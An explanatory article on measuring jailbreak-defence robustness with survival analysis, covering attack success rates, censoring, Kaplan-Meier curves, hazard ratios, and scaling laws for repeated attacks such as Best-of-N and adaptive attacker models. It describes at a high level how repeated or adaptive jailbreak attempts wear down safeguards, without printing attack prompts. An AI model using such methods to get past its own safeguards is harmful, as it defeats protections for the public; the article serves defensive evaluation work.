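# Measuring how well jailbreak defences hold up over time against adaptive attackers

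## Jailbreaks, adaptive attackers and the basics of time-to-event data

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block, such as instructions for building a weapon. Researchers test defences against jailbreaks by attacking them. They usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals they judge to have been achieved within a stated number of attempts.

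An ASR doesn't show when the successes occurred. Suppose two defences face the same 100 harmful requests, with ten attempts allowed at each. Defence A fails on the first attempt at 60 of the requests and never on the other 40. Defence B blocks the first nine attempts at every request, then fails on the tenth at 60 of them. Both have an ASR of 60%. An attacker who stops after three attempts at each request gets 60 answers from A and none from B. An attacker willing to make twenty attempts has good reason to keep going against B, because its failures had only just begun when the test stopped. *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) similarly argues that a model that resists 20 attempts offers different security from one that fails on the third, but a success-or-failure score does not distinguish between them.

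Medical statisticians and reliability engineers use survival analysis, also called time-to-event analysis, to estimate how long patients survive or machines run, even when many are still alive or working when observation stops. To apply it to jailbreaks, a researcher has to specify what counts as a failure, who is attacking, and how time is measured.

### Defences, judges and success rates

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes the common defences. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down harmful requests. Classifiers are separate models that screen prompts (input classifiers) or screen answers before the user sees them (output classifiers). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with its prompt. With account monitoring, the developer looks for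 users who keep trying to misuse the model and bans them. Developers combine these defences. OpenAI's account of preparing its Astra model for release lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, offline detection and threat disruption. An attacker has to get past refusals and classifiers again with every prompt, but a ban ends the whole series of attempts. A laboratory test that lets attackers retry without risking a ban misses this effect.

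A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, but the threshold differs by study. Cunningham and colleagues require it to work on a majority of the target queries in a specific domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of leading models by the research organisation FAR.AI, requires an ASR above 75% in at least one domain. A technique that works on 60% of requests would therefore count as the event in the first study but not in the second. The developer Anthropic has pointed out that there is no agreed framework for describing jailbreak severity, so every study has to state what it counts as the event.

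A judge must also decide whether each attempt succeeded. The judge can be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model, and it labels each response 1 for success or 0 for failure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge from the success criterion it approximates, because the two can differ a great deal. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). One attack scored 96.0% when the judge only checked that the response contained no refusal phrase, but 2.7% when a language model graded how specific and convincing the answer was. Of 50 responses to that attack from one model, 31 only restated the request.

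Nguyen and colleagues write the ASR with both the judge *J* and the attempt limit *K* in it:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}_{J,K}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t\le K:\ J(q_i,y_{it})=1\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of goals, $q_i$ is a goal, and $y_{it}$ is the model's response to attempt *t* at that goal. A goal counts once, however many attempts it took. The name is slightly misleading because, as Chouldechova and colleagues stress, the rate is a share of goals, not of attacks. If every attempt at a goal has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. When *p* is 1%, this chance is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90 attempts.

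Two ASRs with different limits therefore estimate different things. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing them to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another, and they found this mistake in published work. Generation Exploitation had a reported ASR of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for an older attack, GCG, on the same model. But Generation Exploitation drew 392 responses for each goal, while GCG drew one. If each response had a 1% chance of achieving a goal, at least one of 392 responses would succeed 98% of the time. The exact quantity a study tries to estimate is called the estimand, and for a jailbreak defence it has to include the attacker, the target, the clock and the horizon.

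Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless responses as successful jailbreaks, there is a 63% chance that it will report at least one success in 100 independent attempts against a defence that never failed.

An adaptive attacker changes method in response to the defence and to earlier failures. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) compares such an attacker with a static one. The static attacker sends one ready-made prompt per goal. The adaptive attacker is a second language model that writes a prompt, reads the reply and revises the prompt, for up to ten attempts. On the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B without any defence, the attack success rate (ASR) was 34.0% under the static attacker and 74.3% under the adaptive one. With the best defence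 tested, the rates were 9.7% and 45.0%.

Most of that rise came from repeated attempts. On a sample of 100 goals, the static attacker beat the best defence on 11 and the adaptive attacker on 48. A third attacker, which never saw the replies and learned only that each attempt had failed, succeeded on 41. The 7-goal gap between the adaptive and third attackers is well within chance. An "adaptive" ASR thus mixes the effect of trying again with the effect of learning from the defence, and separating them requires a control like the third attacker. Bayoumi and colleagues also note that their rates are lower bounds, since a more determined attacker would make more than ten attempts.

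### The clocks

Time can be measured in several ways, and a limit of ten attempts applies to only one of them. Within a single attack, the obvious measure is the number of attempts. Topol sends an identical prompt up to ten times. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which tests AI agents, counts the strategies an attacker has tried for each harmful goal.

Time across a whole campaign can be measured as the attacker's effort, in working hours, computation or money. The UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak against the older model and more than seven hours to develop one against the newer model. The two jailbreaks had similar success rates (98% and 89%). Timm and colleagues found that a universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Bayoumi and colleagues needed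 about four minutes of computation per goal on one consumer graphics card.

The remaining clock is calendar time since release, which matters most to the public. On this clock, a defence can fail as soon as the model is released. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked on the new model without modification.

How long a defence lasts can be measured in queries, hours of attacker effort or calendar time, and there is no fixed rate for converting between them. Cunningham and colleagues had human red-teamers (testers who play the attacker) work on an exchange classifier and on a two-stage version that uses less compute. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got harmful detail on more than five of eight target questions. The two systems had nearly the same rate per thousand queries, at 0.00885 and 0.00878.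 Measured in hours, the two-stage version looked weaker, because its vulnerabilities took 33 hours to find on average, less than for the exchange classifier. Neither comparison is precise, because the testers found only two vulnerabilities in one system and five in the other. Calendar time also depends on how many attempts attackers make each day. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, the first success takes about 100 days on average at 10,000 attempts a day, and about one day at a million attempts a day, even though the defence is the same.

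### Why the rate of successes changes

On any of these clocks, successes rarely arrive at a steady rate, partly because attackers learn, which pushes the rate up. They find out from failed attempts where a defence is weak, and a jailbreak that took one expert days to find can spread to people who could never have found it themselves.

Attacks also tend to achieve the easy goals first, which lowers the observed success rate in later steps. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that TAP, an automated attack that refines its prompt in steps, had 477 successes against Claude Fable 5, 247 of them at the first step. The yield had dropped sharply by the third step. The remaining goals may have been harder from the start, so the yield could drop even if the model became no more resistant and the attacker no less effective. Statisticians call such unmeasured differences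 frailty.

Defenders also patch jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues rewrote the public ones they collected because they expected exact copies to do worse, given that providers patch widely shared jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute points out that nobody can patch jailbreaks in open-weight systems, because the developer no longer controls the copies. A patch in the middle of a test also causes trouble, because the sessions before and after it attacked different defences. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes attackers and defenders as co-evolving, so all of these forces can act at once on the calendar clock.

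### Events, censoring and hazards

Survival analysis studies the time from a starting point, called the time origin, to an event. For a jailbreak defence, the event is a break, which is the first success against the defence by the study's definition. The time origin can be the first attempt at a goal, the start of a red-teamer's session, or the day of release. The time from origin to break is a random quantity, *T*.

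Testing often stops before anyone finds a jailbreak. Statisticians call the time to the jailbreak censored, meaning that it is only partly known, and in red-teaming this nearly always means that only a lower bound is known. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its own staff, government bodies and outside firms had attacked the safeguards of Claude Fable for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. The time to the first one was therefore longer than the testing, by an unknown amount. Prices can be censored too. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives only an estimated minimum price of $14,000 for a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Lower bounds like this are inferred from failed attempts. If each attempt had an independent chance *p* of success, the probability of 1,000 failures in a row would be $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5%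 when *p* is 0.3%. That many failures would make larger values of *p* implausible, but would not show that *p* is zero or give any information about other kinds of attack.

The survival function is the probability that the defence is still unbroken after time *t*:

$$S(t)=\Pr(T>t)$$

The complement of the survival function, $F(t)=1-S(t)$, is the probability of a break by *t*. *Helpful to a Fault* calls it the discovery function. An attack success rate (ASR) with a limit of *K* attempts estimates $F(K)$, one point on the curve.

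The hazard is the rate of breaks at time *t* among targets not yet broken. When the clock counts attempts, it is a plain conditional probability:

$$h(t)=\Pr(T=t\mid T\ge t),\qquad S(t)=\prod_{u=1}^{t}\bigl(1-h(u)\bigr)$$

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, use this pair of equations for a neighbouring problem, in which the event is a chatbot's first wrong answer under pressure from the user and conversations still correct after eight turns count as censored. The product on the right has an easy reading: to survive ten attempts, a defence has to survive the first, then the second given that it survived the first, and so on. On a continuous clock such as hours, the hazard becomes a rate per unit of time:

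$$h(t)=\lim_{\Delta t\to 0}\frac{\Pr(t\le T<t+\Delta t\mid T\ge t)}{\Delta t}$$

Hazards distinguish the two defences, which the ASR could not do. Defence A has a hazard of 0.6 at the first attempt and zero afterwards, while Defence B has a hazard of zero for the first nine attempts and 0.6 at the tenth. Both survival curves end at $S(10)=0.4$.

The hazard ratio of two defences at a given moment is the first defence's hazard divided by the second's. A ratio of 0.5 means that, among targets still unbroken at that moment, breaks occur half as fast under the first defence as under the second. Cox regression, the standard method in medicine, assumes in its basic form that the ratio is the same at every *t*, so that one number describes the comparison. If the ratio changes with *t*, the hazards are non-proportional and no single number is enough.

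### A Kaplan-Meier estimate by hand

The Kaplan-Meier estimator draws the survival curve from data that include censored times. Take ten invented red-team sessions against one defence, with working hours as the clock. Five sessions ended in a break, after 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12 hours. The other five stopped without one, after 4, 6, 9, 20 and 20 hours, because the testers had other work to do. At each time $t_i$ at which a break occurs, the estimator takes the number of breaks $d_i$ and the number of sessions still running and unbroken just before it, $n_i$, and multiplies:

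$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

At hour 2, all ten sessions are running and one breaks, so the estimated chance of a session lasting past hour 2 without breaking is 9/10. At hour 3, nine are running and one breaks, which lowers the estimate to 9/10 × 8/9 = 0.80. The session that stopped at hour 4 is no longer counted as running, but it doesn't lower the estimate. At hour 5, seven sessions are left and one breaks, so the estimate falls to 0.80 × 6/7 = 0.69. The table continues the calculation to the last break and includes the results of two common mistakes.

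| Hour of break | Sessions still running | Factor | Kaplan-Meier S(t) | S(t) if censored sessions are dropped | S(t) if they count as never broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 9 | 8/9 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 7 | 6/7 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 5 | 4/5 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 3 | 2/3 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Dropping the censored sessions leaves only the five that broke, so the defence appears certain to break within 12 hours, and the median time to a break comes out at 5 hours instead of 12. Topol's paper contains a similar error. It reports a median time to jailbreak of two attempts for Llama 3.2, but 90% of the prompts had still not broken the model after ten. Two attempts can only be the median among the few prompts that succeeded. The median for all the prompts is more than ten attempts.

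Counting the censored sessions as permanent successes of the defence instead understates the chance of a break by hour 12, giving 50% where Kaplan-Meier gives 63%. The session that stopped at hour 4 is counted as surviving hours 5 to 12, when nobody was attacking. An ordinary ASR of "five out of ten" has the same error whenever sessions stop at different times. If every session runs to the same limit unless it breaks first, as in Topol's experiment, the error disappears up to that limit, and Kaplan-Meier survival at the tenth attempt is exactly one minus the ASR.

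The estimator assumes that the sessions that stopped had the same prospects as those that went on. If testers quit when they see no way in, the censored sessions were the harder ones, and the curve makes the defence look weaker than it is. Statisticians call this defect informative censoring. Topol uses "informative" as praise, to mean that a prompt that fails ten times is evidence of robustness, but censoring at a fixed limit of ten attempts is not informative in the statistical sense.

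Ten sessions is also a very small sample. The last step of the curve is based on only three of them. Greenwood's formula, the usual way to calculate the standard error of a Kaplan-Meier estimate, gives a standard error of 0.19 for the final value of 0.37, so a rough 95% interval is about 0 to 0.74.

### Two measures of effectiveness

With survival curves for a defended and an undefended model, there are two natural ways to say how effective the defence is at time *t*. Let the subscript 1 stand for the defended model and 0 for the undefended one:

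$$E_{\text{hazard}}(t)=1-\frac{h_1(t)}{h_0(t)},\qquad E_{\text{risk}}(t)=F_0(t)-F_1(t)$$

The hazard measure is one minus the hazard ratio. It describes what the defence is doing at that moment for targets that have lasted so far. The risk measure is the difference in the probability of a break by *t*, and it keeps account of everything since the clock started. (Restricted mean survival time, the average unbroken time up to a fixed horizon, is a further summary of the same curves.)

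The two measures can differ even when the defence never changes. Suppose each attempt breaks the undefended model with probability 0.2 and the defended one with probability 0.1. The hazard measure is 50% at every attempt. The risk measure starts at 10 percentage points, rises to 27 at the sixth attempt, and falls to 4 by the thirtieth, when attackers have broken nearly every target with or without the defence.

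The hazard and risk measures can also differ in sign. Suppose the undefended model has a hazard of 0.30 at every attempt, while the defended model has a hazard of 0.05 for the first five attempts and 0.40 after that, because attackers have worked out the defence. At the sixth attempt the hazard ratio is 1.33 and the hazard measure is −33%, so targets that have lasted this long are more likely to break with the defence than without it. But 54% of defended targets have broken by the end of that attempt, compared with 88% of undefended ones, so the risk measure is still positive, at 35 points. A developer deciding whether to replace the defence before attackers make a sixth attempt needs the hazard measure, while one estimating how many attackers will have got through by then needs the risk measure.

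The two measures also disagree in Bayoumi and colleagues' results on Qwen. The best defence lowered the ASR by 24.3 points against the static attacker and by 29.3 points against the adaptive one, so by the risk measure it did slightly better against the stronger attack. It did worse by cumulative hazard, $-\ln S(t)$, which is the total hazard up to time $t$. The defence removed about 75% of the cumulative hazard under the static attacker but only about 56% over ten adaptive attempts. The attackers differed in their prompts as well as in the number of attempts, so these figures don't isolate the effect of more attempts.

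## Theory: why the rate of successful attacks changes over time

Even when a defence doesn't change during a test, selection lowers the rate of breaks as the easy requests drop out, while learning by the attackers raises it. These two effects can cancel out, and it is impossible to tell from a record of first breaks alone whether they have.

### Why the hazard falls when nothing changes

Suppose an attacker tries the same harmful request repeatedly, and each attempt independently succeeds with probability θ. The number of attempts up to the first success then follows a geometric distribution, as Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) note in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*. For that one request, the hazard is θ at every attempt.

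A test set contains many requests, and θ differs between them. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that θ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. Its mean is $a/(a+b)$, which is the pooled hazard at the first attempt. Requests with a high θ tend to break early and leave the pool. After *k* − 1 failures each, the requests that remain follow a Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* + *k* − 1, and the mean of that distribution is the pooled hazard at attempt *k*:

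$$h(k)=\frac{a}{a+b+k-1}$$

The hazard falls at every attempt, although no request has become any harder. The survival function that goes with it is

$$S(k)=\frac{\Gamma(a+b)\,\Gamma(b+k)}{\Gamma(b)\,\Gamma(a+b+k)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,k^{-a}\quad\text{for large }k,$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. In the long run, survival falls as a power of the number of attempts.

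Feng and colleagues used *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 4 in a simulation. With these values, the hazard is 9.1% at the first attempt, 2.8% at the 11th and 0.4% at the 101st. About 26% of requests are still unbroken after 100 attempts and 11% after 1,000. If every request had the average risk of 9.1% at each attempt, fewer than one in 10,000 would still be unbroken after 100.

Differences in difficulty between requests would therefore produce a falling hazard, such as the one Topol found with identical prompts, even if neither the model nor the attacker changed. These differences seem to be stable across models. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) ranked 159 harmful requests by how many attempts each took to break, and compared the rankings across models. The rank correlations were typically between 0.6 and 0.8, so a request that was hard to get past one model was usually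 hard to get past another. Correlations were lower, at 0.3 to 0.5, for a model with a defence called circuit breaking, which may protect against a different set of requests.

### Success rates under repeated sampling

Best-of-N, the attack in that paper, suits the theory because the attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts. It sends randomly altered copies of a request until one succeeds or the budget of *N* copies runs out. With 10,000 copies, the ASR was 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both 2024 models. The first 100 copies gave an ASR of 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two Claude 3.5 Sonnet figures imply that the average hazard was about 0.5% per attempt over the first 100 attempts and about 0.01% over the next 9,900, roughly a fiftyfold fall.

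Hughes and colleagues found that their results roughly followed the curve

$$-\ln \mathrm{ASR}(N)=c\,N^{-d}$$

When the ASR is close to 1, the left side is nearly equal to 1 − ASR, the share of requests still unbroken. Feng and colleagues point out that the curve therefore agrees with the Beta model at large *N*, with *d* in the role of *a*. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the ASR at 10,000. On text, the predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average and were too low for the models with the highest final ASRs.

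For some models, including Claude 3 Opus, the observed curve flattened at large *N*. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to their grading. They stopped attacking a request as soon as an automated judge reported a success. If human graders later rejected that success, they recorded the request as unbroken, even though they had not attacked it any further. Such a request is censored at the attempt where the attack stopped, because it did not face all 10,000 attempts.

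Feng and colleagues forecast from less data. They made 100 attempts at each of 159 requests, fitted the Beta distribution, and predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts for twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true θ, was off by 12.04 points and never overestimated the ASR. If all 100 attempts at a request fail, this method sets θ to zero, when it could easily be one in 500.

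Feng and colleagues' data also show that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters the text did worse on the first attempt than one that uses a trained model to write additions to the prompt. By 15 attempts it was ahead, and at 1,000 its success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the other attack. This depends on the parameter *a*. A smaller *a* puts more requests near zero risk, so survival falls more slowly. (One passage in the paper says the opposite, but its formula for the number of attempts needed gives this direction.) They also caution that *a* and *b* are specific to one combination of requests, attack, model and judge, so a forecast doesn't carry over when any of these changes.

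In the Beta model there are always some requests with a risk arbitrarily close to zero, so the hazard keeps falling towards zero. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, consider what happens if there is a minimum risk instead. They show that if even the safest requests have some chance of producing an unsafe answer, survival after many attempts is approximately

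$$S(k)\approx C\,k^{-\nu}e^{-\mu k}$$

Here μ measures the risk of the safest requests, and ν depends on how rare such requests are. When μ is zero, survival falls as a power of *k*. Otherwise the exponential factor eventually makes it fall much faster. The hazard, which is the slope of $-\ln S$, is about $\nu/k+\mu$, so it falls at first and then levels off at μ.

Halder and colleagues tested this on Llama and OLMo models, with another language model, Mistral-7B, as the judge. Survival followed the power law for harmful requests sent without an attack, and the power-exponential law under two established automated attacks. The result also depended on the target model. Under attack, the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct departed clearly from the power law, while a stronger model, listed as GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to it. They conclude that a strong attack on a weak model leaves no request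 nearly safe. However, the theorem describes only very large *k* and assumes a particular shape for the distribution of risk near its safest end.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both laws. He tried up to 10,000 random alterations of each of 400 harmful requests and measured the exponent of the power law at each point along the curve. The exponent of a true power law is constant, but the one he measured rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. Biroli explains the rise by assuming that the logarithm of a request's risk follows a bell curve, which leaves fewer requests near zero risk than the Beta distribution does. When fitted to the first 100 attempts, his model predicted the share of unbroken requests at up to 10,000 attempts to within a factor of about 1.2. Feng and colleagues' Beta model was off by a factor of 1.7 on one language model and 1.9 on the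 other. A growing exponent would also explain the forecasts in the Best-of-N paper that were too low.

Biroli attributes the switch to exponential decline to the finite size of the test set. Once attackers have broken nearly every other request, the curve depends only on the hardest one, and if that request has the same chance of being broken on every attempt, the decline is exponential. When he drew random subsets of his 400 requests, the switch came later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts. For one small Qwen model, the switch came at about 100 attempts under a lenient judge. Under a stricter judge, Biroli's model of the decline puts it at about 20,000.

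| Risk across requests | Survival after many attempts | Hazard at attempt *k* |
|---|---|---|
| The same risk *p* for all | $(1-p)^k$ | *p*, constant |
| Beta distribution (Feng and colleagues) | $C\,k^{-a}$ | close to $a/k$ |
| Bell curve for the log of the risk (Biroli) | falls faster than any fixed power | falls slightly more slowly than $1/k$ |
| Minimum risk μ (Halder and colleagues) | $C\,k^{-\nu}e^{-\mu k}$ | close to $\nu/k+\mu$ |

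Multiplying the estimated hazard by the attempt number *k* is a quick way to compare these laws. At large *k*, the product is flat under the Beta model, rises slowly under Biroli's, and rises linearly if there is a minimum risk.

Biroli's data are good evidence for a finite-set effect, but he tested random alterations rather than the attacks that Halder and colleagues used. A strong attack raises the risk of every request, so it would also bring on the finite-set effect sooner. Both explanations fit what Halder and colleagues saw, and repeating their experiment with many more requests would help decide between them.

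A judge's false positives can also make the curve exponential by themselves, because a steady rate of them gives even an unbreakable request a constant hazard. Biroli's two judges flagged 4.4% and 0.3% of the same answers as unsafe, and in a blind audit a human agreed with only 14% of the first judge's flags but 79% of the second's. He used only open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, so his constants are not estimates for today's leading models.

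All of these laws assume that the attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking this by dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. In its main experiments, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00. For a model that gives the same answer every time, the ratio would be close to zero, and the hazard would fall to zero after the first attempt because every later attempt repeats it.

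### A helpful defence with a hazard ratio above one

Selection is a bigger problem when a test compares a defended model with an undefended one, because it happens faster in the undefended model. Suppose half the requests are easy, with a 0.30 chance of success per attempt, and half are hard, with a 0.01 chance. With the defence, the chances on every attempt are half as large, at 0.15 and 0.005.

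| Attempt | Unbroken before it: undefended / defended | Easy requests among these: undefended / defended | Hazard: undefended / defended | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% / 100% | 50% / 50% | 0.155 / 0.078 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 66% / 80% | 26% / 38% | 0.086 / 0.061 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 53% / 67% | 11% / 28% | 0.042 / 0.046 | 1.08 |
| 11 | 47% / 57% | 3% / 17% | 0.019 / 0.030 | 1.59 |
| 22 | 41% / 47% | 0.1% / 4% | 0.010 / 0.010 | 0.99 |
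| 51 | 30% / 39% | 0% / 0% | 0.010 / 0.005 | 0.51 |

At attempt 11, attackers break the remaining requests 1.59 times as fast with the defence as without it, even though the defence still halves the risk for every request and leaves more requests unbroken at every stage. The ratio is above one because easy requests make up 17% of those remaining with the defence, but only 3% of those remaining without it. Without the defence, attackers have already broken nearly all the easy requests. The defence has kept many of them unbroken, and these still break at 15% per attempt. The ratio peaks at 1.66 at attempt 13, then returns towards 0.50 as the easy requests run out with the defence too.

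The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made this criticism of hazard ratios in a 2010 commentary. In a randomised trial the two groups are alike at the start, but later hazard ratios compare only the survivors, and the treatment has influenced who survives. *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* (Post, van den Heuvel and Putter, 2024) describes this as a loss of randomisation, because treatment and risk factors become dependent among survivors even if they were unrelated at the start. In Hernán's example, a trial of hormone therapy, the hazard ratio fell from 1.81 in the first year to about 0.70 after six years, which could suggest that a harmful treatment had become protective.

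The bias can arise even when the treatment works equally well for everyone. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, describe an invented trial in which a drug halves the hazard in two groups of patients, one with three times the other's baseline risk. The pooled ratio still drifts away from 0.5. Survival curves avoid this bias because they count everyone from the start, and the pooled curve is the average of the groups' curves.

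This matters more when the risks are more unequal. In Dumas and Stensrud's invented trial, the pooled ratio has only reached 0.51 by the fifth year. Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, argue that Hernán's followers have overstated the bias. In the paper's simulated trials, the treatment doubled the hazard and half the participants were in an unmeasured high-risk group. On average, the estimated ratio fell below one only when the high-risk participants had at least 20 times the hazard of the others and about 60% of all participants had the event. When fewer than 15% had the event, the bias was small even with a tenfold difference in risk.

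Differences this large are rare in medicine but can be ordinary in jailbreak tests. Biroli's fit for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct implies that a request one standard deviation easier than average is about 34 times as likely to break per attempt as a request one standard deviation harder than average. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the ratio is only about three. A reversal caused by selection is therefore plausible for some models and unlikely for others, and the risk is greatest in tests that run until most requests break. Testers have to measure how much requests vary in difficulty to know whether a reversal is plausible for a given model.

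Abrahamowicz and colleagues also stress that many changes in a hazard ratio are real. Patients who receive a kidney transplant have 2.8 times the mortality of those still waiting in the first weeks, but only 0.3 times after a year, because the danger comes from the operation rather than the new kidney. A jailbreak defence could likewise weaken because attackers have learned how it works, so a tester can't dismiss every rising ratio as an artefact.

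### Leaky and all-or-nothing protection

Vaccine researchers distinguish between two kinds of partial protection. Edlefsen (2014), in *Leaky Vaccines Protect Highly Exposed Recipients at a Lower Rate*, defines a leaky vaccine as one that lowers everyone's chance of infection at each exposure. An all-or-nothing vaccine protects some people completely and the rest not at all. For a jailbreak defence, each attempt is an exposure. A leaky defence makes each attempt at every request less likely to succeed, while an all-or-nothing defence permanently blocks some requests and has no effect on the others.

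A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish a leaky defence from an all-or-nothing one. Suppose that, without a defence, each attempt at any request has a 20% chance of success. A leaky defence that halves this chance and an all-or-nothing defence that completely blocks half the requests both reduce the attack success rate (ASR) to 10% on the first attempt. After 10 attempts, the ASR is 65% under the leaky defence and 45% under the all-or-nothing one. After 30 attempts, it is 96% and 50%. *Vaccine failure mode determines population-level impact of vaccination campaigns during epidemics* attributes the same gap in its simulated epidemics to vaccinated people who are exposed to the disease more than once.

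The hazard ratios also differ. The leaky defence's ratio stays at 0.50 here because all the requests started equal. Under the all-or-nothing defence, closed requests make up a growing share of the remaining requests, so the ratio falls from 0.50 at the first attempt to about 0.10 at the eleventh, and the defence seems to be improving even though it hasn't changed.

When requests are unequal, a leaky defence seems to weaken instead, as in the two-group example. Edlefsen shows the same effect for a hypothetical vaccine that halves the risk per exposure, in a population where 5% of people are at high risk. When the high-risk group has about eleven times everyone else's exposure to infection, the hazard ratio rises by 5.5% over the trial. As he increases their exposure, the rise reaches a maximum of 55% and then shrinks, because nearly all the high-risk people in both arms have been infected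 by the end of the trial.

Real defences probably lie in between. *Heterogeneity in malaria exposure and vaccine response* lists two intermediate types of vaccine. One gives partial protection to some people and none to others, and the other gives everyone some protection, in degrees that vary from person to person following a Beta distribution. A classifier that reliably recognises some topics and is erratic on others would resemble a mixture of these. The most important question for a determined attacker is whether there are requests that no attack can get through, and no number of failed attempts can prove that there are.

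### When attackers learn

Vaccine researchers face a similar question when protection seems to wane. *Competing Heterogeneities in Vaccine Effectiveness Estimation* lists three possible causes: immunity may really be fading, new strains may have arrived, or the most susceptible people may have been infected already. With jailbreaks, real waning corresponds to attackers learning, since each attempt at a given request becomes more likely to succeed.

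*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) provides some evidence of how much attackers can gain by learning. It tested attackers who choose from a stock of existing jailbreaks, either at random or using bandit algorithms, which shift their choices towards whatever has worked so far. When the stock contained only the ten weakest jailbreaks, the learning attackers had an average ASR of about 50% across 15 models, compared with about 20% for random choice. These are final success rates, so they don't show how the hazard changed from one attempt to the next. The gain also varies between settings. In Bayoumi and colleagues' experiment, reading the model's replies gave the attacker no clear advantage.

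Learning and selection can cancel exactly. On a continuous clock, a common model gives each request a frailty *Z*, which multiplies its hazard. *Z* has a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance *v*. If an attacker's hazard against an average request is λ(*t*), and Λ(*t*) is the total of λ up to time *t*, the pooled hazard is

$$h(t)=\frac{\lambda(t)}{1+v\,\Lambda(t)}$$

The numerator of the pooled hazard rises as attackers learn, and the denominator grows as the easy requests disappear. If attackers improve exponentially, with $\lambda(t)=h_0e^{vh_0t}$, the denominator equals $e^{vh_0t}$ and the pooled hazard stays constant at $h_0$.

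With $h_0$ = 0.05 per hour and *v* = 1, attackers are ten times as effective after 46 hours as they were at the start. By then only 10% of the requests are unbroken, and these are on average a tenth as vulnerable as the original set, so the hazard is still 0.05 per hour. A test with identical requests and attackers who learn nothing would have the same hazard and survival curve. More sessions of the same kind would estimate that curve more precisely but could not distinguish between the two explanations.

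Some questions can be answered without knowing why the rate of successful attacks changes. Davidov and colleagues calculate a lower bound on how many attempts at a request will fail before one succeeds. The bound is valid even if each attempt depends on earlier ones, provided that testers set the number of attempts at each request before they see any responses and that future requests come from the same source as those tested. It can't show what would happen with more experienced attackers or a different set of requests. To predict that, a developer needs to know how much each cause contributes to the change.

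### Data that separate learning from selection

One remedy is to keep attacking each request after the first success, since a successful attack, unlike a patient's death, can happen more than once. If each request gets 100 attempts regardless of the outcomes, any variation in success counts between requests beyond what chance would produce measures frailty directly. Feng and colleagues fit the Beta distribution to counts of this kind. Biroli measured each request's risk in two separate experiments, and the results correlated at 0.85 for one model and 0.96 for the other, which suggests that the risk is a stable property of the request.

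The order of successes can show whether an attacker was learning. If every attempt on a request has the same chance of success, successes are as likely early in the series as late. If they cluster towards the end, the attacker was improving. But when an attacker adapts, one success affects later attempts, because the attacker can reuse what worked. Testers therefore need several independent series for each request and have to wipe the attacker's memory between them, which is easy when the attacker is a language model.

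It also helps to record how long each attacker had already worked on this defence, which requests they had tried, and what feedback they had received. Analysts can then compare the hazard for experienced and inexperienced attackers on the same requests. Selection among attackers can still bias this comparison, because those who carry on for 40 hours may have been more skilled from the beginning, and analysts could mistake that skill for learning.

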